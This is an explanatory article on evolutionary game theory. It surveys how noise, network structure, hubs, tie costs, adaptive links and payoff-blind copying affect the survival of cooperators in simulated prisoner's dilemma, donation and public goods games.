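The approximation treats a player who has just started to cooperate as if it had, on average, as many cooperating neighbours as any other cooperator. In a small colony, the newcomer usually has only one, the neighbour it copied. It then earns 1 while every defector next to it earns at least T, so without noise none of them copies it. In the approximation, many newcomers already have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2, which is more than a defector earning T if T is below 2.

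Szabó and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with larger groups of sites. Blocks of two by two players already give the right shape, in which the threshold peaks at moderate noise and is 1 at both ends. Blocks of three by three come closer to the simulated values. For the Kagome lattice, a single triangle is enough to get the limit of 3/2.

The pair approximation is much more reliable under weak selection, where Ohtsuki and colleagues used it to derive the rule b/c > k. Under strong selection, the outcome can depend on the exact arrangement of a few players.

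### How does this fit the weak-selection theorem?

The theorem that the Fermi rule never favours cooperation holds for β close to zero, which means very high noise. The lattice threshold also falls to T = 1 there, so the two results agree where both apply. On the square lattice, cooperators do best at K = 0.32, or a β of about 3, where a player who compares itself with a neighbour earning 1 more copies that neighbour 96% of the time. The weak-selection formulas for takeover hold only when β is well below 1/N, but this β is about 500,000 times 1/N even on the smallest lattices in these simulations, which have 160,000 players.

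The theorem is also about the chance of taking over, while the lattice thresholds are about coexistence.

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) derive the high-noise limit by a different method in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*. Their equations track the share of players with each strategy and each number of cooperating neighbours on a large network without loops. They too find that the benefit cancels out when K is large, so the share of cooperators in the donation game falls whatever the ratio of benefit to cost.

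Takiguchi and Nemoto also derive a minimum benefit that applies at any level of noise. A cooperator next to a defector has at most k − 1 cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most (k − 1)b − kc. The defector earns at least b, because it has that cooperator as a neighbour. The cooperator can come out ahead only if b/c is more than k/(k − 2). With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

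### The donation game needs a much larger benefit

In simulations of the donation game on the square lattice, cooperators need far more than that minimum. With payoffs measured in units of b, Hauert and Szabó find that at K = 0.1 cooperators survive only if the cost is below 2.11% of the benefit, which means the benefit must be more than 47 times the cost. On the same lattice, cooperators need a benefit of just over twice the cost under copy-the-best, and the death-birth rule under weak selection favours cooperation once the benefit is about four times the cost.

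Cooperation again does best at a noise level K of about 0.3. The highest cost that cooperators can bear falls to zero when noise is very low or very high, and no benefit is then large enough to sustain them.

Cooperators can withstand more temptation in the weak prisoner's dilemma than in the donation game. If we rescale the donation game so that two cooperators earn 1 each, its threshold at K = 0.1 corresponds to T = 1.022 and S = −0.022. In the weak game, where S is 0, cooperators at the same noise survive up to a T of about 1.036. The negative S in the donation game thus reduces how far T can exceed 1 before cooperators die out by around 40%.

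Low noise also helps defectors to survive. At K = 0.1, they never disappear from a large square lattice if cooperating has a cost, and they persist even if it brings a bonus instead, as long as the bonus is less than 6.9% of b. A lone defector among cooperators gets help from four neighbours, while each of those neighbours gets help from only three. If the bonus is small, the defector therefore earns more than they do, and one of them copies it. The two defectors then have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn less than the cooperators around them, so one soon switches back. Defection moves around the lattice in this way without spreading. Noise sometimes removes a lone defector by chance, and at the lower noise of K = 0.06 defectors survive a bonus of up to 8.6%.

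Hauert and Szabó also studied a version where players play with their four nearest neighbours but copy their four diagonal neighbours. This splits the lattice into two halves, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Players on black squares help and exploit only players on white squares, but copy only other players on black squares. At K = 0.5, cooperators survive if the benefit is about 25 times the cost. Above about 135 times, one half has more cooperators than the other, although the rules treat both halves the same. Above about 560 times, usually everyone in one half cooperates and everyone in the other half defects and exploits them. Noise matters here too, since at a benefit of 200 times the cost, cooperators die out in both halves if K is very low or very high.

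Hauert and Szabó (2024), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, find a similar result for two species on separate lattices, where individuals help the other species but compete with their own. At K = 0.1, cooperators survive if the benefit is about 44 times the cost, close to the 47 times for a single lattice.

### The same question in group games

Takiguchi and Nemoto mainly study the public goods game, in a version where each player earns a payoff only from the group it forms with its four neighbours. Without noise, cooperators survive if r, again the factor that multiplies the contributions, is above 2.5. As noise rises, the threshold approaches 5, the group size, as in the weak-selection results for the Fermi rule. Simulations with 100,000 players on a random network mostly agree with the equations.

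*Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023) finds a different pattern for the same game on the square lattice. Only the ratio of K to the contribution c matters, because every payoff is proportional to c. Cooperators do best when K is about a quarter of c, where they survive once r reaches about 4.3. When noise is very low, they need an r of about 5.

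Flores and colleagues explain this by looking at the case without noise, where cooperators on the square lattice take over if r is above 5 and die out if it is below. Noise therefore can't hurt them below 5 or help them above it. The triangular lattice, where groups have seven members, has two turning points, at r = 3.5 and r = 7, and both strategies coexist in between. There, noise helps cooperators just below 7 but harms them just above 3.5, so they survive at the lowest r when there is no noise.

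This agrees with the pattern for triangles in the prisoner's dilemma. The random network fits less well, since a large random network has almost no triangles, yet cooperators still survive on it without noise down to r = 2.5. Szabó and colleagues proposed their condition for the weak prisoner's dilemma, and it does not seem to carry over to this game.

### What if players copy each other's noise level?

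In all these models, the researcher chooses K and gives every player the same value. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, let K evolve. Each player starts with a random strategy and its own K, typically between 0.001 and 2. When a player considers copying a neighbour, the Fermi rule with the player's own K gives the probability of copying. The player makes two separate random draws with that probability, one for whether it copies the neighbour's strategy and one for whether it copies the neighbour's K.

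On a large square lattice, one value of K always takes over, even though cooperators and defectors continue to coexist. This value is close to, but not the same as, the one that gives the most cooperators. This is probably because players copy K from their neighbours, so players with the same K end up next to each other. Where that K suits cooperators, players have more cooperating neighbours and earn more, so others copy them.

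This works only if some players start with a K at which cooperators can survive. Otherwise defectors take over, everyone earns 0, and the values of K then spread by chance, like strategies in the voter model.

On the Kagome lattice, where low noise is best for cooperators, K falls as low as the model allows if T is above 1.182. Below that, the result depends on the starting values of K. At T = 1.17, the share of cooperators has two peaks, one at K = 0 and one at a moderate K. If everyone starts with a very low K and small random changes are possible, K drifts down to zero. If higher values are present at the start, a moderate K takes over.

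Copying doesn't always lead a population towards the conditions that suit cooperation best. In the public goods game that Flores and colleagues study, a player who copies a cooperator also copies the size of its contribution, c. Only the ratio of the noise K to c matters, so changing the contribution acts like changing the noise level. At K = 0.1, cooperation does best when cooperators contribute about 0.4. But if some players start with larger contributions, those contributions can persist when r is between about 4.4 and 5, leaving fewer cooperators than if all cooperators gave 0.4.

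The reason is that contributions also affect other players' payoffs. A player who gives 0.5 next to one who gives 2 is in much the same position as a defector, receiving more than they give. But the large contributors benefit too. At r = 4.77, a cluster of players who each give 2 dies out when surrounded only by defectors, but survives next to players who give 0.5. Large contributors take over places that the more successful small contributors would otherwise hold.

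### Players who remember

In a well-mixed population without memory, cooperators do best at β = 0, when payoffs don't matter. This changes when the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulates such a population with the Fermi rule. A strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. Players copy whole strategies, and mutation regularly introduces new ones.

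Nowak sets the cost of cooperating in the donation game very high, at 95% and 99% of the benefit. With payoffs averaged over games and measured in units of b, cooperation is greatest when β is between about 10 and 5,000, and it declines under stronger selection. The best K on the square lattice, 0.3, corresponds to a β of about 13 if payoffs are averaged over the four games instead of added. That is near the lower end of Nowak's range, but the reasons for the two optima differ.

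In the repeated game, selection has to be strong enough for players to notice that those who cooperate with each other earn more. But a population of defectors must also be able to change. Mutation occasionally produces players who behave like tit-for-tat, cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against those who defect. A single such player gains nothing, because it has nobody to cooperate with, and it needs some luck to survive until others like it appear. If players copy strictly according to payoff, chance plays too small a role, and the population can remain stuck in defection for a long time.

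Cooperation can also break down after it is established. As long as nobody defects, players who always cooperate do as well as those who would retaliate. A cooperating population can therefore drift towards strategies that are too lenient, and defectors then spread. In a large population with frequent mutation, many different strategies are present, which slows this drift. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population cooperates almost all the time if between 0.5% and 5% of updates are mutations. If fewer than 0.01% are, it spends more time defecting than cooperating. Above 5%, mutation overwhelms selection. At β = 10,000, the range of mutation rates that works is narrower.

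When players have memory, a larger population helps cooperation, whereas without memory it makes it harder for a lone cooperator to take over. With 100 players, frequent mutation shortens periods of cooperation, and Nowak finds that payoffs stay low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 or 10,000 players, a suitable mutation rate and strong selection, cooperation is common even when the cost is 99.7% of the benefit.

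## What changes when players have unequal numbers of neighbours, or choose them?

Most of the models so far give every player the same number of neighbours. In real social networks, some people have far more contacts than others, and people drop contacts and make new ones. Both matter for cooperation. A player with many neighbours, for example, plays many games and can earn a lot.

### How hubs help cooperators

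In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, where most players have only a few neighbours but a few, the hubs, have very many. They built some of these networks with the Barabási–Albert model, in which players join one at a time and tend to link to those who already have many neighbours. Players added up their payoffs and used proportional imitation. Cooperation became the more common strategy over the whole range of T from 1 to 2. On the square lattice with the Fermi rule, cooperators die out once T passes about 1.08, even at the best noise level.

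In a small example, two hubs are neighbours, one cooperating and one defecting. Each also has 20 leaves, players with no other neighbour, and half of each hub's leaves cooperate. With T = 1.5, the cooperating hub earns 10. The defecting hub earns 16.5, with 1.5 coming from each of its 10 cooperating leaves and 1.5 from the other hub.

Here the constant Φ in proportional imitation is the largest payoff gap in one game times the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours, or 1.5 × 21 = 31.5. The defecting hub's cooperating leaves earn nothing, so each copies the hub with probability 16.5/31.5, about 52%. The cooperating hub's defecting leaves earn 1.5, so each copies the hub with probability 8.5/31.5, about 27%. If neither hub switches, the hubs' earnings change roughly as follows.

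| Rounds played | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 4.3 |

When a leaf copies its hub, it lowers the hub's payoff if the hub defects and raises it if the hub cooperates. The defecting hub therefore earns more than the cooperating hub for only one round. After five rounds, the defecting hub copies the cooperating hub about half the time when it compares the two payoffs. It makes that comparison only once in 21 rounds on average, but the cooperating hub no longer has any neighbour who earns more than it does.

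The outcome in this example also depends heavily on the first few rounds. Under copy-the-best, the cooperating hub sees the other hub's payoff of 16.5 and defects at once. Its leaves, who have just copied its cooperation, then earn nothing and defect in the next round, so all 42 players are defectors after two rounds. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) describe a general pattern in which cooperators and defectors coexist in the population as a whole when everyone has about the same number of neighbours. On uneven networks, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem, and the strategy that gets far enough ahead tends to take over.

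### Which hubs, and which game?

Hubs do most for cooperation when they are linked to each other. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation collapses if the links between hubs are removed. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compares Barabási–Albert networks with scale-free networks that have the same distribution of neighbour numbers but random links. Cooperators withstood worse sucker's payoffs (S) on the Barabási–Albert networks, where the oldest players have the most neighbours and are usually linked to one another, so cooperating hubs can support each other.

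On both kinds of network, a negative S harmed cooperators more than a high T did. A cooperator with n neighbours, d of whom defect, earns n − d + Sd when R = 1. The cooperating hub in the example, with 11 defectors among its 21 neighbours, earns 10 if S = 0, 4.5 if S = −0.5, and −1 if S = −1, which is less than its leaves earn. The weak prisoner's dilemma, where S = 0, leaves out the loss from defecting neighbours. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperating hub has a positive payoff only if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate.

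Roca and colleagues find that uneven networks mainly help in the snowdrift game, where S is positive and a cooperator gains from every neighbour. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit is limited and depends heavily on the copying rule. Under copy-the-best, cooperators do better on random networks with moderate differences in the number of neighbours than on scale-free networks. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, also find that moderate unevenness is best.

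How much cooperation a network supports depends on more than how many neighbours each player has. Nath (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, shows that scale-free networks can differ widely in cooperation even when their lists of neighbour numbers are identical. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studies scale-free networks in which a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, as in real contact networks. Cooperators in these networks form clusters that shield them from defectors, much as on a lattice. Under some conditions these clusters sustain cooperation better than the hubs do, and unequal numbers of neighbours can even hinder it.

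### What if ties cost something?

A cooperating hub earns a lot partly because it plays many games. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, tested how much of the effect comes from this by charging every player a cost h for each neighbour, whatever either player does. The cost leaves the dilemma unchanged because it lowers all four payoffs equally. He simulated 5,000 players on scale-free networks with an average of eight neighbours per player, and on random networks where everyone has exactly eight.

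When everyone has eight neighbours, h makes no difference, because all players pay the same total. On scale-free networks it changes the result completely.

| Cost per tie (h) | Where scale-free networks have more cooperators |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.24 | Hubs lead, and cooperation is higher, as in the earlier studies |
| 0.3 | Only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | Only for T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

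Once h reaches 0.24, players with many neighbours earn less than players with few, so strategies spread from the leaves to the hubs. In the two-hub example with h = 0.6, the cooperating hub initially earns 10 − 12.6 = −2.6, while each of its defecting leaves earns 0.9, so the hub now copies its leaves.

At h = 2 or more, about half the players on the scale-free networks still cooperated after 5,000 rounds, whatever the value of T, but this was also the share at the start. Players with few neighbours lose the least, so they rarely copy anyone, and some kept their first strategy for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually.

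Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by changing how players count their payoffs. They repeated the 2005 simulations with 10,000 players and got the same high cooperation when players added up their payoffs. When players averaged them, cooperation fell to about the level on lattices and random networks. They also tested intermediate cases by dividing each player's total by the number of neighbours raised to a power d. Cooperation declined steadily as d rose from 0 (the sum) to 1 (the average).

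When payoffs are summed and players have unequal numbers of neighbours, adding the same constant to all four payoffs changes the result. If one player has 20 more neighbours than another, adding 1 to every payoff raises that player's total by 20 more than the other's. In simulations by Tomassini and colleagues, subtracting 1 from every payoff, which is the same as Masuda's h = 1, reduced cooperation. When they added 5 instead, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with mass defection.

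Researchers still disagree about whether adding up payoffs or averaging them is more realistic. Tomassini and colleagues point out that a person with many contacts probably spends less time on each, and that averaging roughly captures the effort of keeping up contacts. They also grant that averaging may understate the effect of hubs. One argument for adding up is that players can see how well off someone is more easily than how many games that person played.

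The cost of cooperating can depend on the number of neighbours too. In the usual donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, so one with 20 neighbours pays 20c. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009) compares this with a version in which each cooperator pays a single cost, divided among their neighbours. It finds far more cooperation in the second version, where a hub pays no more than a leaf to cooperate with all its neighbours.

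### Selection is stronger around hubs

The dispute is partly about selection strength. Suppose players use the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, which is weak selection for two players whose payoffs differ by 1. If payoffs are summed, a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 50. A defecting leaf that earns 1.5 from the hub copies it 99% of the time when it compares payoffs with the hub. The same β therefore gives weak selection between leaves and very strong selection between a leaf and a hub.

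Averaging payoffs removes this difference and puts the leaf ahead, with 1.5 against the hub's 0.5, so the leaf copies the hub only 47.5% of the time. A large cost per tie, by contrast, keeps selection around hubs strong but makes it work against them.

Lowering β for everyone weakens the effect of hubs. Roca and colleagues ran the Fermi rule on scale-free networks with β at 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At 10 the results were close to those for proportional imitation, and the network's influence shrank each time β was lowered. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, calculate that even under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population if it has more neighbours.

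Strong selection around hubs also makes a cooperating population vulnerable. Once their simulations had settled, Tomassini and colleagues switched the strategies of a few players. Switching random players made no difference, but when they switched one to five cooperating hubs, defection sometimes spread in avalanches. With proportional imitation, about one in six populations did not recover within 6,000 rounds. With averaged payoffs, such changes had no noticeable effect.

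The same study found that copy-the-best gives erratic results on scale-free networks. At T = 1.8, cooperation fell at the start of every run, and in about a fifth of the runs it never recovered. When players updated one at a time, cooperation was higher and varied much less, the opposite of what Huberman and Glance found on a lattice. If the largest hub defects among cooperators and everyone updates at once, all its neighbours become defectors in the same round. If they update one by one, the first few to copy the hub reduce its earnings, so the others are less likely to follow. Wu, Xu and Wang had already warned in an early reply, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005), that the result depends strongly on how players update.

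### When players often change for other reasons

People also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' payoffs. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025) models this by letting a player switch strategy for outside reasons with probability μ. Otherwise, the player uses the Fermi rule, with summed payoffs, to decide whether to copy a random neighbour. The outside changes favour neither strategy, so without copying, half the players would cooperate on average. Cooperation counts as favoured if copying raises the share of cooperators above half.

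For frequent outside changes and weak selection, they find that this happens on any network if

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1).

Here κ is the average of two numbers, the mean number of neighbours and the mean number of neighbours that a player's neighbours have. If everyone has four neighbours, κ is 4 and the right-hand side is 1.67. If players have four neighbours on average but their neighbours average 12, κ is 8 and the right-hand side falls to 1.29. Uneven networks therefore make the condition easier to meet.

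Frequent random changes of neighbours don't favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would be favoured only if (R − P)/(T − S) exceeded a threshold that is always above 1, but T − S is always larger than R − P, so the ratio is below 1. In the donation game, the condition simplifies to −c > b/κ, so cooperating would have to bring a bonus instead of a cost. The random changes break up clusters, so a cooperator has no more cooperating neighbours than a defector does. A defector also receives b from each cooperating neighbour and gives nothing back. Only a bonus for cooperating on each tie could make up for this, and it adds up faster for players with many ties.

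Mittal and colleagues checked the condition in simulations with μ = 0.9, at a low and a high β. Neither value favoured cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and they found no value that did when they varied β on uneven networks. The advantage of uneven networks was smaller at high β, especially when players had many neighbours.

When outside changes are rare, however, cooperation can be favoured in a prisoner's dilemma on sufficiently uneven networks, and stronger selection makes this easier, probably because of the hubs. This doesn't contradict the theorem that the Fermi rule never favours cooperation under weak selection, which applies only when everyone has the same number of neighbours. On such networks, Mittal and colleagues find that selection strength β hardly affects the condition for cooperation to be favoured.

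### Simulations on real social networks

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, placed simulated players on two networks taken from real data. One links 1,133 people at a Spanish university who had emailed each other. The other links 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP who had vouched for each other's keys. The simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Players added up their payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma, then all updated at once with copy-the-best.

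On the email network, nearly everyone cooperated when T was close to 1, but only about 15% did when T was close to 2. On the PGP network, the share of cooperators varied by at most 10% over the whole range of T below 2. Triangles do not explain the difference, because the two networks have similar shares of them. When Lozano and colleagues swapped links at random without changing how many neighbours anyone had, both networks gave much the same results, so the difference had to come from who was linked to whom.

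They traced it to communities, groups with many links inside and few to the outside. In the email network, members of a community have similar numbers of links, and there are many links between communities, so defection can spread from one to the next when T is high. The PGP communities have few links to each other and are often organised around a local hub, a player linked to most of the community. Members tend to copy the hub, which makes it hard for a strategy that one of them picks up from outside to spread.

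To test this explanation, the researchers built four artificial networks of 10,000 players in 75 communities, with or without local hubs and with many or few links between communities. The artificial networks differed from the real ones in most other respects, but they reproduced both patterns. Local hubs mainly made cooperation less sensitive to T, while links between communities mainly raised the level of cooperation. The results were similar with proportional imitation, although cooperation fell more steeply as T rose.

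These simulations sum payoffs and set S = 0, the two assumptions that favour hubs most. They show that the arrangement of links can matter as much as the number of neighbours, but they don't show that the PGP users' network would protect cooperators who lose something to every defector they meet.

### Players who choose their neighbours

If players can change their ties, an uneven network can develop on its own. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts let players replace unwanted ties while they also copy each other's strategies. W is how fast ties change compared with strategies. Even when everyone started with the same number of neighbours, any W above 0 led to an uneven network. This included the hardest game they tried, T = 2 and S = −1, which is the donation game with b = 2c.

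Cooperators take over when W is above a critical value, and players' numbers of neighbours are most unequal at that value. In networks where players have many neighbours, this inequality alone could not keep cooperation going, and players also had to be able to change their ties.

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) study the limit in which ties adjust much faster than strategies in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*. Each player has a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1 and, for each unit of tie strength, gives up cx so that the other player gains bx. The strength of a tie is the average of the two players' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 1/2 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors. Players gradually move towards the levels of those they are tied to, and the Fermi rule gives more weight to those with higher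 payoffs.

Let m be the average level of cooperation. When a player with level y meets one with a lower level z, the more cooperative player earns more if

(b − c)m > c(y + z).

At the start, when some players cooperate fully and the rest not at all, y + z is 1, so cooperators earn more if their share is above c/(b − c), which is a quarter when b = 5c. Copying then brings the two groups' levels of cooperation together until they are equal. Just before that, y and z are both close to m, so the condition becomes (b − c)m > 2cm, or b > 3c.

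If b is below 3c, the less cooperative players earn more as the groups come together, so stronger selection lowers the final level of cooperation. If b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), the final level does not fall as the selection strength β rises. If b is above 3c and the share is strictly inside this range, the final level approaches full cooperation as β grows without limit. With b = 5c, the range runs from 25% to 75%.

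Even at β = 0, the final level of cooperation is higher than the initial share w of cooperators. Russell and colleagues show that it equals √(w(1 + w)/2), or 61% if half the players cooperate at first. Cooperators have stronger ties, so other players move towards them more often. If everyone has equally strong ties to everyone else, the level stays at 50% when β = 0, and any selection lowers it. In that case the benefit b has no effect, because everyone receives the same amount.

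Without random changes, no player can become more cooperative than the most cooperative player at the start. Russell and colleagues therefore let each player's level of cooperation drift at random. In a simulation with 11 players, b = 4, c = 1 and β = 5, the players' levels first became nearly equal and then moved towards more cooperation. With equal ties between all players, the same drift led towards defection.

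The switch at b = 3c comes from assuming that cooperating strengthens all of a player's ties and that payoffs are summed. The first assumption makes cooperative players the hubs of the network. With b = 5, c = 1 and half the players cooperating, a cooperator's total tie strength is 0.75 and a defector's is 0.25, and the cooperator earns 1.75 and the defector 1.25. But a defector has ties only to cooperators, while a cooperator also has ties to defectors, so the defector earns 5 per unit of tie strength and the cooperator only 2.3. If players compared these averages, the less cooperative player would have the higher one at any value of b, and there would be no switch.

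## Can copying that ignores payoffs help cooperators?

In most of the rules so far, payoffs influence copying at least a little. But people often can't see what others earn, and they may copy someone to fit in. In the voter model, a player copies a random neighbour. Under conformity, a player adopts the strategy most of its neighbours use. Many models mix one of these rules with payoff-based copying.

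The two rules that ignore payoffs differ in how strongly they follow the majority. The table gives the chance that a cooperator with four neighbours becomes a defector when it updates. The last column uses the formula from *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), a Fermi function of neighbour counts instead of payoffs, with K = 0.1.

| Defecting neighbours | Voter model | Conformity |
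| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.005% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 99.995% |

### Blind copying has no favourite

If players ignore payoffs and the copying rule treats both strategies alike, swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" leaves the process unchanged. So if each player starts with either strategy with equal probability, cooperation and defection are equally likely to take over, on any network. This kind of copying can produce clusters of cooperators, and it removes cooperators more slowly than selection does. But for cooperation to win more often than defection from an even start, some copying must also depend on payoffs.

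In the voter model, if everyone has the same number of neighbours, the probability that cooperation takes over equals the initial share of cooperators, such as 30% if 30% of players cooperate at first. If some players have more neighbours than others, the probability also depends on which players cooperate, because a player's chance of passing its strategy to everyone is proportional to its number of neighbours. A hub with 100 neighbours is 50 times as likely to do this as a player with two, whether it cooperates or defects.

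*Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) simulated 10,000 players who only conformed. On scale-free networks with more than five neighbours per player on average, the strategy that began in the majority took over unless the start was close to even. On rings, cooperation and defection could both survive even when everyone had 12 neighbours. The network therefore affects whether a mixture lasts, but it gives neither strategy an advantage.

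### Which rules let a network help?

Simulations of seven update rules on the same networks support the same conclusion. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T between 1 and 2, and S between −1 and 0. Each player starts with its own probability of cooperating, anywhere between 0 and 1, and updates it every ten rounds. The populations are a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network, the email and PGP networks from the previous section, and a well-mixed population.

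| Update rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs? | Does the network affect cooperation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional imitation | yes | yes |
| Fermi rule | yes | yes |
| Imitation with own payoff | yes | yes |
| Copy-the-best | yes | yes |
| Voter model | no | no, the average stays where it started |
| Best response | no | no, everyone ends up defecting if S is below 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | no | no, 30–40% cooperate on every network |

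The last two rules, best response and reinforcement learning, don't involve copying. Under best response, players shift towards the action that would have given a higher payoff against their neighbours' latest moves. Under reinforcement learning, they repeat actions whose payoff was at least as high as they had hoped for. The figure of 30–40% applies when the payoff they hope for is midway between P and R.

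Using neighbours' payoffs is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation, however. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the Fermi rule and proportional imitation led to full defection on most of the networks, and only those with hubs kept a little cooperation. The published results cover two payoff settings in detail, with ten runs each. The comparison also leaves out conformity and mixed rules, where blind copying can change the effect of payoff-based copying.

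### Blind copying keeps borders moving

A player whose neighbours all use its own strategy can't switch by copying them, so blind copying changes strategies only where cooperators and defectors meet. Random mistakes, by contrast, can put a defector in the middle of a cooperating cluster. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, describe blind copying as interfacial noise.

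Under copy-the-best, groups of cooperators and defectors often stop changing. On the earlier ring with ten cooperators in a row followed by ten defectors (b = 3, c = 1), no player ever switches. Suppose instead that players update one at a time, copying a random neighbour with probability q and using copy-the-best otherwise. A cooperator at the border then becomes a defector with probability q/2 when it updates, and a defector at the border becomes a cooperator with the same probability. The borders drift back and forth until one group disappears, which is why such populations tend to become uniform.

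On the ring, defection usually takes over. Once only two cooperators are left, each earns 1 next to a defector who earns 3, so both soon defect. But a single remaining defector earns 6, and its neighbours usually copy it before it copies them. It disappears without spreading only with probability q/2. At q = 1%, cooperation takes over in about 4% of cases, even though the borders between cooperators and defectors aren't biased toward either side.

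*Social and strategic imitation* (2012) finds the same tendency towards uniformity in a coordination game, where two players do best by choosing the same action. On one- and two-dimensional lattices, any amount of voter copying prevents the population from freezing into separate groups. On complex networks, a mixture of voter copying and copy-the-best leads to a uniform population, but neither does so by itself.

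### When moving borders help cooperators

On a lattice with eight neighbours, disturbing the border between cooperators and defectors can favour cooperators. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, study a strict prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1 and S = −0.7. From a random start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, copy-the-best and proportional imitation each lead to full defection. Under a wide range of mixtures of the two rules, nearly everyone ends up cooperating. A small share of voter copying has a similar effect.

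The payoffs at a straight border show how this works with voter copying. In each row, a defector compares its payoff with the highest payoff among the cooperators it can see.

| What has happened at the border | Defector earns | Best-paid cooperator in view earns | What copy-the-best does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3T = 3.3 | 5 + 3S = 2.9 | The border stays where it is |
| One defector has copied a cooperator | 4T = 4.4 (the defectors beside it) | 6 + 2S = 4.6 | The defectors beside it also switch, and so on along the border |
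| One cooperator has copied a defector | 5T = 5.5 | 7 + S = 6.3 | The new defector switches back |

A blind step towards cooperation thus spreads, and one towards defection is soon undone. With proportional imitation, the advance takes two steps to start. A border defector earns more than the cooperators in front of it, so it copies them only after a nearby cooperator has defected and lowered the border defector's payoff. Cooperation can therefore take a very long time to spread if proportional imitation is rare.

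This depends on the payoffs. Another cooperating neighbour adds 1.7 to a cooperator's payoff, because the cooperator gets 1 from that neighbour instead of −0.7, but adds only 1.1 to a defector's, so cooperators pull ahead when the border becomes uneven. In the donation game, another cooperating neighbour adds b to either player's payoff. An uneven border then gives cooperators no new advantage, and they advance only if b is above 4c, as they do along a straight border. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, another cooperating neighbour adds more to a defector's payoff than to a cooperator's. Cooperators advance along a straight border if T is below 5/3, but after a blind step towards cooperation the neighbouring defectors follow only if T is below 3/2. Uneven borders can also let defectors in, because when T is above 4/3 a defector with six cooperating neighbours earns more than any cooperator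 can.

Vilone and colleagues studied voter copying, in which players copy a random neighbour, on random and scale-free networks of 3,000 players. They set T = 1.4, R = 1 and S = 0, and varied P from 0 to 0.5. At each update, players used voter copying with probability q and otherwise used copy-the-best. With P = 0.05 and about five neighbours per player, a small q slightly raised the final share of cooperators, while a large q lowered it. As P rose, mutual defection became more attractive and cooperation did worse.

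Most of these populations ended up uniform, but some with low P and high q kept both strategies. On random networks with P = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the time until one strategy took over grew about 25-fold for every additional 1,000 players. Copy-the-best turned cooperators into defectors only slowly in this range, so there were always some cooperators left for others to copy.

Voter copying did not always help cooperators. When players otherwise used proportional imitation, it reduced cooperation, and at most 15% of runs ended with everyone cooperating. With death-birth copying, it helped slightly or did no harm, but which strategy took over was close to random, with some bias towards defection. In a well-mixed population, combining voter copying with copy-the-best always led to full defection.

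### A majority of cooperators can defend itself

Conformity can protect cooperation even without a network. In the model by Peña and colleagues, players conform with probability α and otherwise use proportional imitation. In a large well-mixed population, the share of cooperators x changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [(1 − α)(π_C − π_D)/(T − S) + α(2x − 1)].

The first term in the brackets, the effect of payoffs, is always negative in a prisoner's dilemma. The second, the effect of conformity, is positive when more than half the players cooperate. In the donation game, π_C − π_D is −c and T − S is b + c. A population of cooperators can therefore resist a few defectors if α is above c/(b + 2c), which is 20% when b = 3 and c = 1.

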